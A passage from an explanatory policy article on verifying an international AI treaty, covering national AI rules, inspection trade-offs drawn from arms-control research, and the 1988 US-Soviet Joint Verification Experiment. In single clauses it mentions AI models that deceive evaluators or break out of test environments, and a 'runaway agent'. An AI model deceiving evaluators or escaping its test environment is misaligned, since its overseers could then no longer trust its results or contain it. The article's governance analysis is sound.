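Most of the rules in force in 2026 cover the first two checks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so regulators learn little from them about a model that a laboratory keeps for itself.

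The Illinois law on independent audits won't apply until 2028. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test new models, largely with the companies' cooperation. These institutes are building the trained staff that a treaty would need, but they learn little from testing a model about what else its developer has been using its chips for.

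Chinese companies must file generative AI services with regulators, and some services need a security assessment before launch. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. But these duties apply only when a company serves the public in mainland China, so a model trained only for a company's own use would apparently fall outside them. Zhao said a company might also avoid them by publishing a model's weights for others to run.

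China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by a national standards committee, is closer to what a treaty would address. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. However, it is guidance, and Zhao pointed out that it doesn't give independent evaluators a legal right to continuing access.

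The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see some of the work while it is under way, but only because the companies invited them. Chinese regulators can compel a company to cooperate, but they do most of their checking when a service is about to reach the public. Treaty inspectors would need access during training that the company could not withdraw, and no major AI power has yet tried an arrangement that provides it.

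The new US-China incident channel may give both governments a more modest test. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about a runaway agent if the company responsible hasn't told Washington. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff, who Triolo thought could work in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. If the channel works, each side will have some evidence that the other can find out what its own companies are doing.

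### Inspecting a state that may want to hide something

Successful domestic oversight could give a misleading impression of how a treaty would work. A domestic inspector works for a government that wants her to succeed and can use its police, courts and tax authorities to help her. A company that turns her away can be fined or lose its licence. A treaty inspector may face a government that controls the building, briefs the staff and decides when she can visit. An engineer who exposes an illegal training run at home may have legal protection, but one who exposes his own government's secret project could go to prison for treason.

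Domestic oversight is least persuasive as evidence that a country has no hidden data centres. If American regulators searched their own country and found none, Chinese officials would have to trust both the search and the people who ran it. But a government that has never searched can't honestly promise that there are none. Kokotajlo raised this problem in the case of smuggled chips in China. Domestic oversight may therefore do more to help a government keep its promises than to convince a rival that it has kept them.

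Inspections can also reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman model a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building weapons of its own, than keep the deal.

Suppose the inspected state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If access became dangerously revealing only at the level that gave an 80 per cent chance, the two sides could agree on any level in between. If secret military work went on in the same building, access might become dangerous at 50 per cent, and no level would satisfy both. If access never became dangerously revealing, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was, because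 the inspected state could keep opening up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Gan's limit on what governments would spend on monitoring counts only resources, so the loss of secrets would be an additional burden.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose little security risk when the banned activity is large, slow and hard to disguise, and when few other secrets are nearby. For example, a country risks less by letting inspectors watch the few large plants that produce nuclear material than by letting them search many military bases for signs of bomb-making. Daley places AI between these easy and hard cases. A training cluster is a large industrial site that uses a great deal of power, but it may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who checked its workload could learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis.

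Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press and has its military run the relevant sites than for one that leaves their ownership to civilian firms. China is closer to the first kind, so showing that inspections are tolerable in the United States may not reassure Beijing. American companies would have a different reason to refuse inspections, the fear of helping competitors that led Anthropic to redact METR's report.

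A government that refuses inspectors can still be complying. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003. If China refused inspectors after an American halt, Washington couldn't safely conclude that China was cheating.

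The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, shares the R Street Institute's doubt that counting and capping can work for AI, because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology whose users compete over chips, talent and energy. Daley partly agrees. He thinks large training runs are visible enough to monitor for now, but a limit on training would miss the abilities that models can gain by using more computing power while they answer questions.

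If a domestic limit stopped tracking dangerous abilities after a year, a regulator could change it without another country's consent, which is a reason to try limits at home before writing them into a treaty. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate problem from verification, because inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a limit that leaves the danger in place.

### Trials that both sides attend

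Rivals can also test verification methods together before they rely on them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 they still had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions. That year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a nuclear weapon at its own test site while teams from both countries measured the explosion there.

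The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American government favoured a method that estimates an explosion's size from how quickly the shock wave crushes a buried cable. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), it said the experiments had shown that the method worked and was not intrusive. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the experiments allowed the two governments to agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

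The scientists who took part valued the contact as much as the measurements. In the center's *Joint Verification Experiment*, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Avrorin recalled, "Both sides developed a level of trust in each other." American laboratories had developed the cable method for their own use, but the Soviet Union accepted it only after its specialists had compared results with the Americans in person.

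The experiment is weaker evidence that trials can bring about a treaty, because the two governments had signed this one 14 years earlier. Relations had also improved greatly since Gorbachev took power. That fits the argument in Vaynman's 2026 book that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead rivals to risk agreements with intensive verification. The scientists also measured explosions that both sides had announced, and their work in Nevada could not have detected a secret test elsewhere.

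An AI version could begin the same way, with each country training a model of no commercial value. Both teams would estimate the number of training operations from power meters and network devices, then compare their estimates with the true figure. In a second round, the host could hide an oversized run among ordinary customer work to see whether the visiting team found it. The exercise would test the first and third checks in the table without exposing valuable methods, but it could not show that a country had no secret data centre.

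Daley wants such testing to begin before governments fix their positions, perhaps with separate national exercises. He cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He warns that there will not be that much time for AI. Better measurements may not settle the argument, because politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a deal can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying.

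A third country might do some of the work. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes Australia for the role. Australia has no leading AI laboratory to protect, but it is an American ally, so Beijing might prefer a country aligned with neither side.

### Whether building oversight requires a halt

A country can build any of this without stopping AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and also urges Congress to make sure companies can build data centres. The Joint Verification Experiment also took place without a halt in testing. It came more than a year after Gorbachev had ended his unmatched moratorium, and it required two more nuclear explosions.

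Continued development gives auditors large training runs to practise on, whereas a full halt would leave them with old records and staged exercises. But a company that only has to report its runs has little reason to hide one, so a reporting rule is a weak test of whether inspectors can catch cheating. A cap on the size of runs would be a harder test, because work below the limit would continue and some companies would be tempted to exceed it. Inspectors would then have to tell forbidden training from ordinary work serving customers, as they would under a treaty.

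Oversight also reduces a country's lead only slightly, so Washington could build it now and still offer a halt in negotiations. Critics of halting first could support this. But Beijing would learn little from it about whether Washington was willing to stop, because a government that never intended to stop could also find a register of its own chips useful.
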